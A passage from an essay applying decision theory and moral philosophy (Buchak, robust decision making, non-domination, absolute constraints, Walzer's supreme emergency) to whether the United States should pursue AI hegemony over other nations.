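In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak, 2019), the philosopher Lara Buchak proposes a way to be cautious without considering only the worst case. Suppose a student can choose law school, with a 99 per cent chance of a career worth 1 to her, or music school, with a 10 per cent chance of a career worth 10. Music has the slightly higher expected value, 1 against 0.99. A cautious student might square each probability before multiplying it by the value of the career, which makes music worth only 0.1 and law about 0.98. Buchak thinks either way of choosing is rational, but that people who choose for others whose attitudes to risk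 they don't know should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Her argument concerns future generations, but it seems to apply equally to an American official whose AI policy puts Indonesians at risk.

Extra caution can favour dominance over restraint. In the worked example, if m is 12 per cent under both policies and at most one of the four bad outcomes happens, restraint has the lower expected loss, 18.6 against 20.2. With Buchak's squared probabilities, the losses become 32.9 for restraint and 32.3 for dominance, so dominance is slightly better. This happens because caution shifts weight from hegemony, which is likely but has a loss of only 10, towards a rival's dominance, which is less likely but has a loss of 40. An official who scored hegemony and a rival's dominance as equally bad would get a very different answer.

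Buchak's rule also needs probabilities, so it addresses fear of bad outcomes, not ignorance of how likely they are. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates these two reasons for caution. Someone who knew that m was exactly 12 per cent could still be cautious out of fear of a bad outcome, whereas the maxmin rule over a range depends on not knowing the exact probability.

### Robust decision making

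Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND developed a different approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Robust decision making starts from the policies and looks for the conditions under which each would fail. Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate it with a study from 2000 by David Robalino and Lempert, who asked whether governments should fight climate change with carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology or both. The method has six steps:

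1. **Build a model** of how decisions lead to results. Robalino and Lempert simulated a varied population of energy users who affect the economy and respond to it.
2. **List the policies** to compare.
3. **Set a plausible range** for each uncertain quantity and generate many possible futures. Robalino and Lempert used 1,611 combinations of values to stand in for all those the evidence allowed.
4. **Run every policy in every future** and record how much worse it does than the best policy for that future.
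5. **Search the results** for the few factors that decide where each policy does badly. The combination of taxes and subsidies did well when both severe climate damage and certain departures from textbook economics were at least moderately likely.
6. **Look for futures that defeat the leading policy,** use them to design a better one, and repeat.

An analyst could do the same for AI hegemony by varying how hard alignment is, how fast a lead shrinks, how China responds to American moves and how often inspectors would miss a secret data centre. She might find that restraint fails mainly where inspectors miss many sites and China would rather win than share, while dominance fails where alignment is hard and China reacts by racing. Officials would then not need to agree on m to see that better inspection is worth paying for, or to design an agreement that lapses if inspectors lose access.

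The model is the weak point, because nobody has measurements for AI hegemony comparable to those climate researchers started from, such as the amount of carbon dioxide in the air before industrialization. Running more simulations does not correct a wrong assumption that they all share.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject estimates of extinction risk as a basis for policy. They want governments to prefer measures that suit a range of estimates and to respond faster to new evidence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they develop this idea into a policy they call resilience, under which governments would monitor how people use AI and how it fails, fund research on its risks and strengthen defences against harm. They prefer this to keeping powerful AI in a few hands, which they think creates single points of failure. Their advice is robust if people can still control AI, but it is much less clear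 whether it would be enough if a system escaped.

### Good enough in most futures

Lempert and his colleagues often advise choosing a policy that does reasonably well across many futures rather than one that does best in a few. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011) call this robust satisficing in *What Makes A Good Decision?* The decision-maker asks what outcome would be good enough and picks the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

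Suppose the official in the worked example would accept any expected loss up to 22. With m between 4 and 20 per cent, dominance meets that standard over 61 per cent of its range and restraint over 71 per cent, so she chooses restraint.

Mogensen and Thorstad defend robust satisficing by comparing it to an election in which each admissible probability casts a vote. If each votes only for the best policy, similar candidates can split the vote. In the example, restraint is best for about 60 per cent of the possible pairs of values of m, and dominance for about 40. But if officials list two nearly identical treaties as separate options, each may get only about 30 per cent, and dominance wins. Approval voting, in which each voter supports every acceptable candidate, avoids this. Robust satisficing works like approval voting, provided that policies are judged acceptable by a fixed standard. Lempert's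 group usually defines acceptability by regret, so adding an option can change which of the others count as acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad reject that definition, partly because an outcome can be catastrophic even when nothing better was available.

Mogensen and Thorstad discuss several objections without claiming to have answered them all. The most serious is that anyone who says a policy is acceptable over "71 per cent of the range" treats every part of the range as equally important, which looks like assigning probabilities. They suggest replying that if no single probability is correct, a measure of the range is not a probability of being right. But they note that researchers in the field often describe the true probabilities as unknown, which implies that true probabilities exist.

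Even if approval voting beats voting for a single favourite, some other voting method might beat both. Decisions made this way also have no record of success, because their long-term results are still decades off.

Robust satisficing can be manipulated in the same way as the other rules. If the upper bound for m under restraint rises to 25 per cent, restraint is acceptable over only 54 per cent of its range and the official switches to dominance. She would switch back if she lowered the acceptable loss from 22 to 15. An interested party can therefore argue about the standard as well as the bounds, though outsiders can at least easily inspect a standard announced in advance.

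### The value of being able to change course

An official who expects to learn more has a reason to prefer choices she can reverse. The example with two theories shows how much learning more might reduce her expected loss. Suppose she considers the two theories, that a lead protects and that a race endangers, equally likely. If she must commit now, restraint has the lowest expected loss, 18.6. If she could first find out which theory is true, she would choose the right policy for it and lose either 12.2 or 10.6, an average of 11.4. Waiting to find out would therefore be better if the delay itself added less than 7.2 to her expected loss.

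Real evidence would be less decisive. A study that identified the true theory 70 per cent of the time would be worth 2.4, but one that was right only 55 per cent of the time would be worth nothing, because restraint would do at least as well whatever the result. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if someone uses the time to collect evidence good enough to change the decision.

When probabilities are missing, officials can ask how many options a first step leaves open. In 1972, the operational researchers Jonathan Rosenhead, Martin Elton and Shiv Gupta proposed scoring each first step by the share of acceptable long-term plans that it leaves possible. If there are ten acceptable plans for AI, and an agreement to pace development leaves eight possible while a crash programme leaves five, the scores are 0.8 and 0.5. However, this method treats every plan as equally valuable, and the scores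 depend on how finely someone divides the list of plans.

Neither dominance nor restraint is wholly reversible. A government that holds off building a superintelligence can still build one later, but it cannot recall one that has escaped. But if a rival secretly overtakes it while it waits, it may never regain the lead. It is more useful to compare how reversible particular steps are. A two-month pause could leave most of the American lead intact, whereas a two-year pause might not. The United States can lift a ban on chip exports, but it can't take back chips it has let China buy. However, a long ban may lead China to build its own chip industry, which would remain after the ban ended.

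Past investment can also make a formally available choice impractical. Gardiner (2004) describes how existing power plants and other equipment made it hard for the United States to meet its target under the Kyoto climate treaty. Companies had installed a significant amount of that equipment after the government promised in 1992 to stabilise emissions. Data centres could have the same effect. If investors put trillions of dollars into them on the assumption that nothing will slow AI down, a later government that wants an agreement with China will face enormous pressure to refuse one. Governments could preserve the option of an agreement at lower cost by acting before construction, for instance by requiring new sites to include the equipment that foreign inspectors would need.

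## Whether deep uncertainty favours moral constraints

Rules for choosing under uncertainty treat life under a hegemon as a loss to weigh against other losses. Some philosophers think that ruling over other peoples breaches a constraint, which is a moral limit that a better expected outcome does not by itself justify breaking. Constraints look attractive when nobody can trust the probabilities, because a government seems able to follow a constraint without relying on them.

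### Non-domination as a cost, a goal or a constraint

Non-domination is freedom from anyone's unchecked power to interfere, even if the holder uses that power kindly or never uses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard example of slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone. He could start whipping them tomorrow and no law would stop him. Civic republicans, a school of philosophers unconnected with the US Republican Party, conclude that the slaves are unfree even when nobody interferes with them.

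Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, applies this to countries. He wants a world in which no people is dominated by its own state, another state, an international agency or a multinational company. By that standard, an American hegemon would wrong Indonesians simply by being able to shut down their data centres at will. Aschenbrenner's coalition would promise China noninterference, but the coalition's power would stay unchecked if nobody else could enforce the promise. *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness* warns that calling a powerful state "benevolent" because others mostly consent can hide its coercion, and that calling it "coercive" can hide real consent. Countries that accepted Amodei's offer of shared benefits might well consent and still have no way to leave.

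Philosophers also disagree about what makes such power wrong. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) answers a critic who would replace the ideal of non-domination with that of non-subordination, which means having no other person as one's master. An AI hegemon would violate both ideals.

A government can give non-domination one of three roles in its decision, and what an estimate can justify depends on the role. The table uses the costs and probabilities from the worked example.

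| Role of non-domination | What the official compares | When she may seek hegemony |
|---|---|---|
| One cost among others | Total expected loss | If it lowers the chance of misalignment by more than 1.6 percentage points |
| A goal to promote | Expected loss from domination by anyone | If the chance of a rival's dominance under restraint is above 15.5% |
| A constraint | Nothing | Never, whatever the estimates |

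If the official treats domination as a loss to be weighed against benefits, a large enough benefit can always outweigh it. If she doubles the loss from hegemony to 20, the required cut in misalignment risk rises to 6.6 points, and at 30 it rises to 11.6. Anyone who can persuade her that hegemony would cut the risk by that much can still justify it.

Treating non-domination as a goal, as Pettit has mostly done, also makes the decision depend on an estimate, this time of China's prospects. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney distinguishes a goal from a constraint by asking whether the theory would require someone to commit one forbidden act to prevent several more. Someone who treats non-domination as a goal would accept American rule over a few countries to prevent Chinese rule over many, while someone who treats it as a constraint would refuse.

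Whom the constraint protects also matters. Pettit has argued that only states that represent their people have a valid claim against domination by outsiders. An advocate of hegemony could add that the Communist Party does not represent the Chinese people, so overpowering it would wrong nobody. *The Domination of States (2016)* rejects Pettit's premise, arguing that whoever dominates a state, representative or not, dominates its people in their basic power to constitute a political order, and that promoting individuals' freedom from domination cannot justify this. If so, the constraint protects 1.4 billion Chinese people whatever one thinks of their government.

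The newsletter Nonzero doubts that American power would go unused. It notes that China has not launched a military assault on a sovereign state since 1979, and lists American attacks since then that it considers illegal, from Grenada in 1983 to Iran in 2025 and Venezuela in 2026. The comparison leaves out how each government treats its own citizens, and for much of that time China had little ability to fight far from home. It is still a good reason not to assume that American hegemony would do no harm. On the republican view, hegemony would be domination even if the power went unused, so the record affects only how harsh that domination would be.

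### Rules for people who cannot trust their own judgement

One argument for constraints starts from the bias of the people judging the risks. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the philosopher Richard Hare imagined an archangel who knows everything and favours nobody, and so could work out the best act in each case. Real people are ignorant, hurried and good at deceiving themselves, so Hare thought they would usually do more good by following firm, simple principles. He thought they should calculate mainly when choosing those principles or when two of them conflict.

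Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, applied a similar idea to power in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He suggests that evolution left people inclined to believe sincerely that they should take power for everyone's good, and then to use it for their own. If so, a leader's feeling that taking power would be righteous is poor evidence that it would help anyone else. Yudkowsky's remedy is the rule "do not cheat to seize power even for the good of the tribe". He defends it because he expects people who follow it to cause less harm than people who make exceptions when they think them justified, not because he thinks the rule is right in itself.

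Suppose a government with the same bias as the source in the earlier calculation decides 100 times whether to seek dominance, and doing so would help in 20 of those cases. It would go ahead in 19 of the 20 and in 64 of the other 80. If a correct bid gains as much as a mistaken one loses, the government would do better to follow such a rule and never try. But if a correct bid gains more than about 3.4 times as much as a mistaken one loses, the government would do worse under the rule than by trusting its biased judgement. An advocate who thinks dominance would prevent extinction will say the ratio is far higher.

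The rule's wording is also open to dispute. An American president who cancelled an election would plainly be cheating to seize power, but a company that trained a better model than its Chinese competitors would not be. Anyone writing a rule against hegemony would have to define when an honest lead becomes an attempt to gain unchecked power.

A deeper difficulty is that rules can be as biased as the people who choose them. In Hare's scheme someone has to choose the principles, and nobody is as free from bias as the archangel he imagines. A defence ministry might adopt "never fall behind a dictatorship", while a country in second place will favour "no nation may dominate". Yudkowsky accepts that the right rule depends on the bias. He imagines minds that exaggerate the harm their own gains do to others, and thinks they would need a rule that "the ends do not prohibit the means", or they would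 refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen.

Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on a rule before anyone knows whom it will favour, just as people in the experiments on bias were less biased when they read the evidence before learning their roles. It is rather late to do this for AI, since everyone knows that the United States is ahead. A rule against hegemony would also bind China if it overtook the United States, but today China would gain from the rule. The argument from bias therefore gives officials good reason to distrust their own case for taking power, but much less guidance on which rule to follow instead.

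### A likely wrong against a possible catastrophe

A successful bid for hegemony would by definition be domination. More than nine in ten of the world's people live outside the United States, and all of them would come under a power they could not check. The catastrophe it is supposed to prevent is conjectural. In the worked example, dominance has a 60 per cent chance of ending in hegemony, while the benefit is a disputed fall of four percentage points in the risk of misalignment. It seems wrong to do something so likely to harm others for such a speculative benefit.

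A medical case seems to support this intuition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. She should obviously prescribe drug A, even though she knows that one of the other two would be better.

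Calculating expected value gives the same answer, however, because an even chance of killing the patient far outweighs a slightly better result for his skin, so Jill doesn't need a moral constraint to reach it. AI also offers no safe option like drug A, since both dominance and restraint carry some risk of catastrophe.

In other cases, people accept near-certain restrictions to prevent uncertain disasters. Health officials may quarantine a thousand healthy travellers because one might carry a deadly virus, and they cannot wait for an epidemic to find out. *The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2004) describes the general trade-off between acting in time and being certain. Britain and France had better reason to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but by then Germany was harder to stop. An extinction risk is the extreme case, because nobody would be left to act on the proof.

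The quarantine comparison is a convincing reply to anyone who demands certainty before acting. But a quarantine lasts a few weeks, the officials who order it may have to obey it, and a court can end it. None of these limits applies to AI hegemony, which nobody can end, so the comparison supports early action that is temporary and open to review much better than it supports hegemony.

### Estimates that outsiders cannot check

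Suppose an American official tells Indonesia that hegemony will cut the risk of human extinction by four percentage points. Indonesians have no access to the models, the intelligence on China or the reasoning behind the number. A court would not normally jail a man on evidence that neither he nor anyone acting for him could examine. It seems just as unfair to put a whole country under foreign control based on an estimate it cannot test.

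Some evidence has to stay secret. A report explaining how a model helped its testers to design a virus would also help anyone else who wanted to design one, and an intelligence agency that published what it knew about a Chinese data centre might expose its source there. Some checks are still possible, however. In some British cases, a security-cleared lawyer examines secret evidence on behalf of a person who may not see it. Nuclear inspectors study confidential plans of foreign plants and report only their conclusions. The United States could let Indonesian or Brazilian experts see its evidence on similar terms.

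Secrecy is also the smaller part of the problem. Estimates of the probability of catastrophic misalignment rest mostly on judgement, so there is little to declassify. If the United States published every test and every intercepted message, an Indonesian could read them all and still reasonably put the benefit of American hegemony at zero. Publication would make it easier to justify a claim that China has a secret data centre, but it would do little to justify a forecast that an American lead will make the world safer.

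Advocates of restraint face the same demand if their policy coerces anyone. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit large data centres, they might need to enforce the limit against a third country that never signed the agreement, and that country couldn't check their risk estimates either. Because the argument is about coercion, it applies more strongly to some steps towards a lead than to others. Building a better model at home coerces nobody. Refusing to sell chips is a harder case, and sabotaging another country's data centre is plainly coercive.

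### How an absolute rule handles risk

Constraints also seem to suit deep uncertainty because a government can obey "do not dominate other nations" without knowing whether the risk of misalignment is 8 or 12 per cent. But it still has to decide how likely a violation must be before the rule forbids an act. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued that there is no good way to set this threshold for absolute rules.

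A rule that forbids any act with the slightest chance of leading to domination forbids nearly everything, including selling chips to an ally that might one day misuse them, while a rule that forbids only acts certain to dominate forbids almost nothing. The natural compromise is to limit the probability of wrongdoing to, say, 10 per cent. Jackson and Smith tested this compromise with a case about two skiers, which Tarsney retells. Each skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save each group only by shooting its skier. In this case, you may kill a murderer to protect others, but you may never kill someone who is endangering them innocently.

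Suppose there is a 9 per cent chance that each skier is innocent, independently of the other. Each shot is within the limit, so the rule appears to permit it. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 17 per cent, so the rule appears to forbid shooting both. Governments could run into the same problem. If ten measures against foreign AI projects each carried an independent 9 per cent chance of giving the United States unchecked power, each would be within the limit, but together they would carry a 61 per cent chance, so Congress could apparently approve them in ten separate bills but not in one.

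Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that constraints protect individual people, and a pair of skiers is not a further person with rights of its own, so we should consider each skier separately. This reply works less well for the ten measures if they all affect the same Indonesians, because each person then faces the full 61 per cent risk.

Tarsney offers a reason for setting the limit in a particular place. He starts from the principle, which is very hard to reject, that one should never choose an option if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. Suppose a man has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. Keeping a promise would be the best outcome and breaking one the worst, with an enjoyable game and needless painting in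 between. If there is an even chance that he promised, painting gives him a 50 per cent chance of the best outcome and no chance of the worst, while going to the game gives him a 50 per cent chance of the worst and no chance of the best. Painting is at least as good at every level, so he should paint. If the chance that he promised is below 50 per cent, the principle no longer requires him to paint.

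If there is also a one-in-three chance that his team will lose and spoil his afternoon, the limit falls to 40 per cent. Tarsney adds that enough uncertainty about other things that affect the value of his options can bring the limit close to zero. This may be the most direct argument that uncertainty favours constraints. However, Tarsney's result assumes that the extra uncertainty has known probabilities and is the same for every option. Under deep uncertainty nobody knows those probabilities, and a bid for hegemony would change them.

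The worked example's 60 per cent chance of hegemony is above Tarsney's simple limit of 50 per cent. But his argument assumes that the alternative is certain not to break a constraint, whereas in the example restraint has a 10 per cent chance of ending in hegemony. Tarsney also admits that 50 per cent is far too high a limit for serious wrongs; a judge, for example, should not convict a defendant who has a 49 per cent chance of being innocent.

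Barrington (2022) notes in *Deontological decision theory* that absolute moral theories can guide risky choices if people ignore sufficiently small chances of violating a duty. This applies Buffon's threshold to wrongdoing and has the same weakness, because a government could divide a large risk into pieces small enough to ignore.

These puzzles are less of a problem when an absolute rule is applied to an open bid for hegemony than when it is applied to the ten separate measures. The man with the tickets is not trying to break a promise, and the marksman is not trying to kill an innocent skier, but a government that sets out to make other nations unable to resist its will is aiming at what the constraint forbids. Someone who fires at a rival from so far away that he has a 5 per cent chance of hitting him is still attempting murder. An absolute rule can therefore condemn a deliberate bid without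 setting a probability threshold, but it needs one to judge chip bans or a large domestic data centre.

### Supreme emergency

Few philosophers would keep to a moral constraint if doing so would let the world end. Threshold deontology, which the legal philosopher Michael Moore has defended, holds that a constraint binds until the harm of obeying it becomes large enough. On this view, you may not torture one innocent person to save five others, but you may do it to save a city. This threshold is an amount of harm, whereas the limit in the skier case was a probability of doing wrong.

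Suppose the constraint against dominating other nations stops applying when domination would save at least 100 million expected lives. With 8 billion people alive, a bid for hegemony would have to reduce the risk of extinction by at least 1.25 percentage points. The bid would be permitted if an analyst estimated a reduction of four points, or 320 million expected lives, but not if they estimated one point, or 80 million. If they also counted 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, any reduction above one in 100 million would be enough. A constraint with this threshold therefore depends on the same disputed numbers it was supposed to make unnecessary.

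Michael Walzer's version is harder to satisfy with a calculation. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he allowed governments to override the ban on attacking civilians only in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both imminent and of the gravest kind. His main example is Britain after the fall of France in 1940. A Nazi victory seemed close, it would have been an extraordinary disaster, and bombing German cities was almost the only way to fight back. Walzer thought the bombing was defensible in that period, but he condemned its continuation after the Soviet Union and the United States had joined the war and the danger had receded. Most of the German civilians killed by bombing died in those later years.

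Human extinction or a permanent dictatorship would be grave enough for Walzer's test, but imminence is harder to show. The LEAP experts' estimates for an AI catastrophe run to 2100, whereas Britain in 1940 faced an immediate threat. Marcus Williams's reported estimate for the next three years would make the danger imminent, but it assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so it supports those measures at least as well as dominance.

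Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can fairly object, if progress is very fast, that imminence is the wrong test, because it may be too late to stop a rival's system once it is visibly weeks from superintelligence. Imminence matters mainly because an imminent threat is easier to confirm and leaves fewer alternatives. A government might show in another way that a threat is real and that few alternatives remain, for instance by proving that a rival had a secret project and ignored every offer to negotiate. But most of the present evidence about China's aims is much weaker than that.

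Hegemony fits Walzer's emergency exception poorly, even in a real emergency, for two reasons. First, a bid for AI dominance could create part of the danger it is meant to remove, by hurrying safety work and provoking China, whereas British bombing did not create the German threat. Second, the exception ends with the emergency, but hegemony is meant to last. Walzer's test might permit sabotaging one dangerous training run, but it would not permit permanent control over every other nation unless the emergency were permanent too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI disasters could happen at many stages, including long after the first AGI, so an advocate of hegemony might argue that the emergency is permanent. But a danger that lasts for generations leaves time to build institutions that other countries can share in.

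### Penalties for false alarms

Buchanan and Keohane looked for a middle position between banning preventive force and leaving each government to judge for itself. They would permit military action against a harm that is neither happening nor imminent, but only under rules that hold governments responsible for what they claimed. Their proposal works in stages:

1. A state that wants to act signs a contract with a diverse group of other states.
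2. It presents its evidence to the UN Security Council and agrees in advance to an impartial review.
3. After the action, reviewers compare what they find with what each side said beforehand, and judge whether the force was proportionate.
4. If the claims were false or the force was excessive, the attacker faces sanctions. If the threat was real, the states that opposed action face them instead.
5. If the Council blocks the action, the state may take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar procedures.

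A powerful attacker might refuse to pay, so Buchanan and Keohane suggest making it deposit the money beforehand, as the United States and Iran did in the 1981 agreements that ended their hostage crisis. The Council could also agree to treat votes on the review as procedural, so that no permanent member could veto an embarrassing verdict.

The penalty gives a government a reason to be honest about its doubts. Suppose a strike is worth $20 billion to a government and a false alarm would cost it $50 billion. The government will expect to gain only if it thinks the threat is more than 60 per cent likely to be real. If reviewers would catch only half of all false alarms, that threshold falls to 20 per cent. In both cases, a government that privately puts the chance at 5 per cent will keep quiet. The scheme is much less useful against motivated reasoning, because a leader who sincerely overestimates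 the threat will deposit the money willingly.

The most original part of the plan is that it also holds opponents accountable for their claims. A senator favoured by a chip company, or a Chinese ally on the Council, would risk a penalty for dismissing a danger that turned out to be real. Few other remedies for biased estimates address both overstated and understated risks.

*Governing the Preventive Use of Force (2005)* raises the moral objection that a state is not liable to attack just because others expect it to commit aggression. Buchanan and Keohane cite the criminal law of conspiracy, which punishes people before they carry out a plan. The comparison is reasonable if China plans to dominate others and has begun to act on that plan, but not if it merely has the capacity to dominate them.

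For AI, the main practical difficulty would be verifying the claims. Inspectors could search Iraq for weapons after the invasion, and by early 2004 Buchanan and Keohane could already argue that the United States had failed to show any. Reviewers could likewise search a bombed Chinese data centre for evidence of a secret project, but they could never observe whether China would have dominated the world five years later if nobody had attacked. The Security Council would also be deadlocked, because the United States and China both hold vetoes. The fallback, a coalition of democracies, would include many of America's allies, and Buchanan and Keohane later came to doubt it.

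Such a scheme also could not govern a successful bid for hegemony. Once no other country can resist the hegemon, no reviewer can make it accept a penalty, and a $50 billion deposit is a small price for control of the world. The plan suits a single strike or a forced inspection, after which the attacker still has to deal with other powerful states.

### The expected-value reply

People who prefer to calculate expected value can accept that estimates are biased and uncertain and still reject constraints. They argue that restraint also exposes people to risks they haven't consented to. An Indonesian killed by a reckless Chinese project that nobody stopped gains little from the United States having avoided wrongdoing. A constraint can even lead to more of what it forbids, since a rival may dominate if the United States refuses to.

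Constraints may also protect whoever already has power. In *Republican International Relations*, Wood argues that people might enjoy non-domination internationally only if all nations were equally powerful or if a global sovereign protected the weak. Neither condition holds today, so a rule against new domination would leave much existing domination in place. A ban on preventive attacks especially favours the leading country, because it forbids a country that is falling behind from attacking before the leader's advantage grows.

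Finally, uncertainty alone is no reason to prefer inaction. If an official has no idea whether a bid for dominance would raise or lower the risk of misalignment, her ignorance does not favour holding back. If she knows that her estimates are biased, she should correct them, because a rule that ignores them also discards any accurate information they contain.

Defenders of constraints answer the first point by saying that it is worse to subject people to one's own power than to fail to protect them from someone else's. Many people agree, but they would have to agree even if every probability were known exactly, so deep uncertainty does not support the distinction. Wood's point is a reason to apply any rule to existing powers as well as future ones, but it does not make a new and far larger domination acceptable.

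The claim about inaction is correct, though its consequences may surprise an advocate of dominance. If the official is so unsure about misalignment that she treats its probability as the same under both policies, restraint comes out ahead in the worked example, because dominance is still likely to lead to hegemony and no longer has the speculative benefit that was supposed to justify it. This is the sound part of the argument about likely wrongs and possible catastrophes, and it doesn't require a moral constraint. However, if she rates the harm of hegemony below 6.8 instead of at 10, dominance comes out ahead.

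### How sure a government should be

Yudkowsky remarks that every legal system has some answer to how many innocent people it will jail to catch the guilty, even if nobody writes the number down. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. Taken literally, this means a court should convict only if it is more than ten elevenths (about 91 per cent) sure of guilt. A similar ratio would set the standard of proof for hegemony.

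An advocate of dominance may want to reverse the ratio. If failing to prevent extinction is ten times as bad as dominating the world needlessly, a government can justify dominance when it is only about 9 per cent sure that dominance is necessary. In the earlier calculation, the threat had a 23 per cent chance of being real after a biased warning, which is well above that threshold. Someone who accepts the reversed ratio therefore cannot rule out hegemony because of bias alone.

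But the reversed ratio counts extinction as a possible result of only one of the two mistakes. A mistaken bid for dominance could also end in extinction, through a race that leaves no time for safety or a war that China starts in fear. If so, the two extinction risks largely offset each other. The domination itself then makes a mistaken bid the worse error, so the confidence required to justify a bid rises above one half. A biased government's judgement, which it should trust only 23 per cent of the time, falls well short of that.

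The arguments from bias and from uncheckable estimates therefore still support a high standard of proof. To meet it, a government would need estimates comparing the risk under both policies, made by people with no stake in the result, and evidence examined by representatives of the affected countries. It would also need to show that temporary or shared measures would not be enough. No published case for AI hegemony comes close to meeting this standard. But a case could conceivably meet it, so the arguments do not permanently rule out hegemony for anyone who treats domination as one harm among others.

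Someone who already believes that no nation may dominate the others can rule out AI hegemony now, perhaps with a brief exception for a supreme emergency. That belief rests on a view about how people should treat one another, and uncertainty about AI neither proves nor refutes it. The belief also leaves room for American leadership in AI, because the United States could stay years ahead without dominating other countries if they held a real veto over how it used its most powerful systems.
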